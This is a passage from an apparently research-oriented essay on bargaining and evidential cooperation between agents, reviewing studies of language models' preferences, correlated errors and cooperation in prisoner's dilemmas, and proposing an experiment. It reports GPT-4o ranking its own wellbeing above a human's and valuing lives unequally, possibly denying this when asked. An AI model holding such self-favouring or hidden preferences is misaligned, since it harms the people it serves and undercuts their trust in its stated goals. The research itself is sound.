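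Treutlein gives a simpler example against the variance rule. One player can give up 1 to provide 3 for another, who can give nothing back. The variances are equal, so the rule requires the first player to make the sacrifice for nothing in return. An agent that did not yet know which player it would be might accept such a rule. Treutlein replies that even this agent has some beliefs about its prospects, and that the compromise must look profitable given those beliefs.

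Better weights would not solve the problem in Alice and Bob's game, because no weights pick out a single outcome that both prefer to defecting. If Alice's utility counts more than 1.8 times as much as Bob's, the weighted sum is highest when only Bob cooperates, and he gets 0. If it counts less, the sum is highest when both cooperate, and she gets 2. At exactly 1.8, these two outcomes and all lotteries between them tie. Treutlein expects such ties to be rare among agents with a continuous range of options, but he recommends choosing the outcome first and deriving any weights from it.

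### What happens if there is no deal

The Nash bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, and agents who never negotiate have no obvious one. Treutlein's first candidate is the Nash equilibrium, which is what players would do if their choices were independent. Another is Nash's own "threat point", for which each player chooses a disagreement act to improve their share of the final deal. Using the threat point makes no difference for Alice and Bob, since defecting is also the best threat for each of them, but it does matter in one of Treutlein's examples.

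| | Column's act 1 | Column's act 2 | Column's act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's act 1** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Row's act 2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The Nash equilibrium gives both players 3, and bargaining from it leads to 4 each. But Column can threaten to play act 3, which would leave Row with −3 and lower Column's own payoff by only 1. Bargaining from that threat gives Row 2.5 and Column 4.75, so Row does worse than in the Nash equilibrium.

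Treutlein proves that a compromise based on the threat point is still a dependency equilibrium. Row accepts 2.5 because Row believes that refusing is correlated with Column carrying out the threat. Correlated choices therefore don't rule out extortion. Treutlein doubts that threats should count for much among agents who cannot communicate, since they cannot make threats, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. But he regards the choice of disagreement point as unresolved.

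### Subgroups that do better alone

With more than two players, some of them may prefer a deal that excludes the others. A compromise is coalitionally stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without a deal, and players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating without player 3. Nash bargaining among all three gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so players 1 and 2 would leave. Player 3 gains the most under this compromise because the others can help player 3 a lot, while player 3 can do little in return. An outcome of 5, 5 and 3 is stable, but player 3 gains nothing from it.

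Finnveden's game with three buttons is harder because *i* and *j* can gain $2 each at a cost of $2 to *k*, while all three together can gain a total of only $3. If the disagreement point is zero for everyone, Nash bargaining gives each player $1, so *i* and *j* would each gain more by cooperating without *k*. If the disagreement point is instead the outcome where *i* and *j* do that, including *k* adds one dollar for the three to divide. Then *i* and *j* get about $2.33 each and *k* loses about $1.67, which is close to the loss of $1.50 that Finnveden suggested *k* might accept.

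A game of Treutlein's with the same structure gives a reason not to use the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. In the equilibrium, players 1, 2 and 3 get 5, 5 and 15. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but player 3, who benefits when they pursue separate goals, then gets only 5. No outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, so no deal that gives every player at least their equilibrium payoff can be stable. Treutlein suggests instead setting each player's disagreement payoff to the best they could get alone if the others compromised among themselves in the way that was worst for that player, excluding acts that would serve only as threats. Player 3's disagreement payoff would then be 5 instead of 15.

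He also proves that a stable outcome always exists when each player's utility is a sum of contributions from all the players and a group considering leaving expects the same kind of response from those it leaves behind. A stable outcome may still leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated, as the last example shows.

### When agents favour different solutions

Treutlein leaves open which solution the other agents would choose. The cost of guessing wrong depends on the game. These are the recommendations for Alice and Bob:

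| Rule | Alice | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourny's elimination | Defects | Defects | 4, 4 |
| Sum of utilities rescaled from 0 to 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 18 |
| Nash bargaining | Cooperates 51% of the time | Cooperates | 6.9, 9.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Cooperates 51% of the time | Cooperates | 6.9, 9.1 |
| Nash bargaining or coco value, with payments | Cooperates | Cooperates and pays 8 | 10, 10 |

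Some disagreements are harmless. If Alice uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob uses Nash bargaining, he does exactly what she expects, and the payoffs hardly change. But if she expects a payment and he uses the version without payments, she gets 2 and he gets 18. If she uses Fourny's algorithm and he uses Nash bargaining, she gets 12 and he gets nothing.

The risk of a mismatch also reduces the agents' influence on each other. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Bob will match her decision about whether to seek a compromise. If he seeks one, he uses Nash bargaining without payments with probability *s* and a rule that tells him to defect with probability 1 − *s*. Bob then cooperates with probability 0.9*s* if Alice follows the Nash bargaining plan and 0.1*s* if she defects, so her influence on him is 0.8*s*.

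If *s* is 1, Alice expects about 6.4 from following the plan and 4.8 from defecting. If *s* is 0.5, she expects about 4.2 from following it and 4.4 from defecting, so she should defect even though she is 90 percent sure that Bob will match her decision about whether to compromise. She should follow the plan only if *s* is above about 0.56. If Bob has the same beliefs about Alice, his threshold is only about 0.51, because he has more to gain. But if he knows that her estimate of *s* is too low for her to cooperate, he should defect too.

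## Evidence from AI models built by different developers

Alice's 90 percent confidence that Bob would match her decision was an assumption. Two AI agents would need evidence for such a figure. Researchers have begun to measure language models' preferences, how similarly the models reason, and whether they cooperate more with players they take to be similar. Much of this work uses older or cheaper models, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

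### Goals from training and goals from instructions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random draw with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

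Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, but *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1 percent of the triples sampled.

Larger models also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes this. If they are right, models from different developers may have less to trade than the orthogonality thesis would allow.

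But two models can rank every outcome identically and still have different goals, because some outcomes refer to the model that is answering. GPT-4o's answers, for example, rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A second model with the same ranking would put its own wellbeing first, and the two would be in the same position as the donation game players. Identical rankings give two models a common goal only for outcomes that don't depend on which model is answering, such as property rights for AIs.

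These are also stated preferences, which may not be the goals that guide a model's actions. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The two kinds of answer were therefore somewhat consistent, but no model had to give anything up to get what it said it preferred.

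An AI agent at work usually also has a goal that comes from its instructions, so knowing who built two agents doesn't tell us whether their goals differ. Copies of one model can work for clients with competing interests, and models from rival developers can work for the same client. In the second case, the agents may reason differently but have nothing to trade.

In simple games, models seem to adopt the goal in their instructions. Kundu and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, then had another model classify the reasons it wrote down. Every model they examined gave weight to its own payoff, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Any values the models had acquired in training rarely appeared among the reasons.

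Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. *More at Stake* (2026) gave five models a selfish or a cooperative persona in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more under the selfish persona, but at larger payoff scales Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative one. A selfish player can have good reasons to cooperate in a repeated game, but those reasons shouldn't depend on the scale of the payoffs. The wording of an agent's instructions is therefore an unreliable guide to its effective goal.

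### Whether models reason alike

Accurate models agree on most exam questions because they are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore used two public collections of multiple-choice results to study questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 349 models, 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wrong answer, average pair** | 60% | 42% |
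| **Same wrong answer, if both chose at random** | 33% | 13% |
| **Increase if both models come from the same company** | 2 points | 7 points |
| **Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average** | 13.5 points | 5 points |

The last two rows come from their regressions. In the first collection, accuracy raised agreement far more than a shared company did, while in the second the two effects were similar. Accurate models from rival companies can make very similar mistakes, which bears on Buhler's argument from common origins. However, overlapping training data may amount to a common origin. Some mistakes may match only because one wrong option is plausible, or because the answer key is wrong.

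Even perfect agreement between two models on what to do in a dilemma would not show that either's choice is evidence about the other's. If each cooperates in a random 5 percent of dilemmas, independently of the other, they make the same choice 90.5 percent of the time with no evidential influence between them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in recent models, which consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas whether or not they reason at length first. These models agree almost completely, but an observer who never sees one of them cooperate can't learn what its cooperation would indicate about the others' choices.

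Older models varied more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared two OpenAI models in 100 trials each of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of trials, and o1, which reasons before answering, cooperated in 16 percent. Models from the same developer evidently don't always make similar choices. GPT-4o's choices also depend on the set-up. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, it mixed cooperation and defection at every similarity score.

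*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations converge in competitive games but still differ in cooperative ones. Some of its games pit the models against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, so differences in those games can't come from opponents adapting to each model. If the pattern is general, two models will handle a prisoner's dilemma less similarly than their agreement on exams or in competitive games suggests.

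*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares models' internal representations instead of their answers. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more, and this similarity predicted cooperation better than the four other factors tested, including membership in the same model family. The similarity may reflect shared training data and other design choices that outsiders can't observe. But evidential influence depends on how often one model cooperates when the other cooperates, compared with when the other defects, and a pair's rate of cooperation doesn't show that difference.

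#### Questions about decision theory

According to Epoch AI, DTBench tests how a model thinks about correlated choices, using 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Oesterheld, about problems like Newcomb's. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether to take one box.

Kundu and colleagues asked five models from four developers 150 Newcomb-like questions from Oesterheld's dataset. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Pairs of models gave the same answer at least 62 percent of the time, compared with the 34 percent expected if both answered at random. Some of the questions have correct answers, so part of the agreement may show only that both models understand the decision theories, not that they favour the same one.

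More capable models seem to favour evidential decision theory more. Kundu and colleagues cite this result from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, and credit Oesterheld and his co-authors with finding the trend first. The trend matters for cooperation because an agent has less influence when it is unsure which decision theory the other player uses. However, a model may endorse evidential reasoning when answering a philosophical question and still choose the dominant strategy when it plays a game.

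### Whether models cooperate with players they believe are similar

Whether a model cooperates depends more on whether the other player is likely to reach the same conclusion than on who that player is. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. This is encouraging for agents from different developers, which can't rely on being copies of each other. But some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational", so a shared input can also push two agents towards opposite choices.

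The similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' experiment can be compared with the evidential influence needed to make cooperation worthwhile. Their prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the one between the humans and the paperclip maximiser (3, 2, 1 and 0), so cooperating was worthwhile when evidential influence exceeded 1/2. The six models that switched from defection to cooperation as the score rose reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent.

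If the cooperator still gives up 1, raising the benefit to the other player from 2 to 5 or 10 lowers the required influence from 1/2 to 1/5 or 1/10. With these higher benefits, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 1/2, made no qualitative difference. These models therefore behave roughly like an agent that follows the threshold rule and treats the score as its influence.

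The effect also weakened when the wording or the number of players changed. When Kundu and colleagues described players as, for example, "10% different" instead of 90 percent similar, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. In a three-player game with the same threshold of 1/2, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time.

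#### Scores that are poor evidence

A model should act on a similarity score only if the score is evidence about what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues told models that some scores came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls assigned to each player. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about a quarter and two thirds of cases, respectively, when the score was 100 percent.

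The researchers then gave the five models scores based on real tests and had them play one another. They calculated some scores from how often two models' answers matched. For others, a model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two were, without seeing its own answers. In this game the players' average payoff is 1 plus the share of choices that are cooperative, so the reported payoffs give these rates of cooperation:

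| Basis of the score | Matches between two random answerers | Cooperation, score from matching answers | Cooperation, score from a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personality test** | 25% | 71% | 63% |
| **Moral dilemmas** | 49% | 73% | 73% |
| **Newcomb-like questions** | 34% | 43% | 55% |
| **Expert-level exam** | 0% | 2% | 62% |

The Newcomb-like questions are the most relevant to the prisoner's dilemma, but scores based on them produced less cooperation than scores from a personality test. Each moral dilemma has two options, so two models that answered at random would match about half the time. Treating that score as a measure of evidential influence would give a value of about 0.5 when the true value is zero.

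On the expert exam, the models' answers differed so much that almost none of them cooperated on the basis of matching answers. When the models judged similarity themselves, they cooperated 62 percent of the time. They seem to have found one another's reasoning familiar even when it led to different answers. The models may really be similar, since two people can use the same method and make different mistakes. But they may also have mistaken a shared writing style for a shared way of making decisions.

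GPT-5.4 mini is the clearest example of why matching answers are not enough reason to cooperate. Its answers often matched the other models' on every test except the exam, yet it defected at every similarity score in the first experiment. Another model that cooperates with it because of a high score will get nothing. The score correctly describes how much the two models agree about personality and morals, but the other model's choice does not influence GPT-5.4 mini's.

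#### Better evidence of similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a signal that is harder to exploit than an exam score. A model can answer an exam like everyone else and then defect. In the paper's setup, each player submits a policy, such as a program, and both learn how different the two policies are. A typical policy cooperates if the difference is below a threshold and defects otherwise. A player who switches to always defecting may raise the measured difference and so lose the other's cooperation. Even a causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to cooperate, because the choice of policy causally affects the other player.

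Past behaviour in similar games may also be better evidence than an exam. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents which plan optimally in simple social dilemmas consistently settle into stable cooperation. The researchers' explanation is that the agents infer that they behave alike, so each treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence about what its partner will do. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents see records either of their play with each other or of how each played against the same third parties. Records of play against third parties allow a cleaner test of superrationality, because neither agent has a past favour from the other to return.

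Such records could be short. Za and colleagues used 5 to 10 scenarios per model to predict its behaviour in new scenarios, and explained about half of the variation on average. Predictions like these would help one agent anticipate what another will do. To estimate its influence on the other agent's choice, the agent would also have to know how the prediction changes with its own choice.

### An experiment with unequal payoffs

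None of these studies varies similarity and payoff inequality together. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation, but did so for both players. These studies therefore don't test whether similarity still produces cooperation when one agent has more to gain.

An experiment could combine two of their payoff tables, giving the first to model A and the second to model B.

| | Defects alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperates alone | Influence needed |
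|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | above 1/5 |
| **Model B** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 1/2 |

Suppose the experimenters tell both models that each has an influence of 0.4 on the other. Three ways of reasoning then lead to different choices:

- If each model looks only at its own threshold, A cooperates and B defects.
- If A also works out that B will defect, it no longer expects its own cooperation to make a difference, so both defect.
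- If both look for a joint plan, A can cooperate for certain while B cooperates with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. A gains from this plan if B's probability is above 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5, and B gains if it is below 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The last possibility exists whenever the influence is above about 0.32, because the product of the influences and leverages is then more than 1. The models in the existing experiments choose probabilities instead of single acts, so they could carry out such a plan. To see whether they agree on a plan, the experimenters would compare the probability B chooses with the probability A expected.

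A control condition should use payoffs that only look unequal. For example, both models could have B's payoffs, with one model's multiplied by 100 and reduced by 20. Any change in behaviour would then come from how the numbers look. Another condition could keep the payoffs symmetric but give the models different goals, with one earning money for a hospital and the other for a bank. Running every condition both with copies of one model and with models from different developers would separate the effect of different goals from that of different training.

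The experimenters would also need to measure influence instead of announcing it. They could give each pair many differently worded dilemmas and compare B's rate of cooperation when A cooperates to its rate when A defects. The comparison should cover only dilemmas in which the choices were hard to predict from the wording. Otherwise two models could look correlated because both cooperate when the benefits are large, which each could have known before deciding. Since an agent acts on its own estimate of its influence, the experimenters should ask each model, before it chooses, how likely the other is to cooperate under each of its own options.
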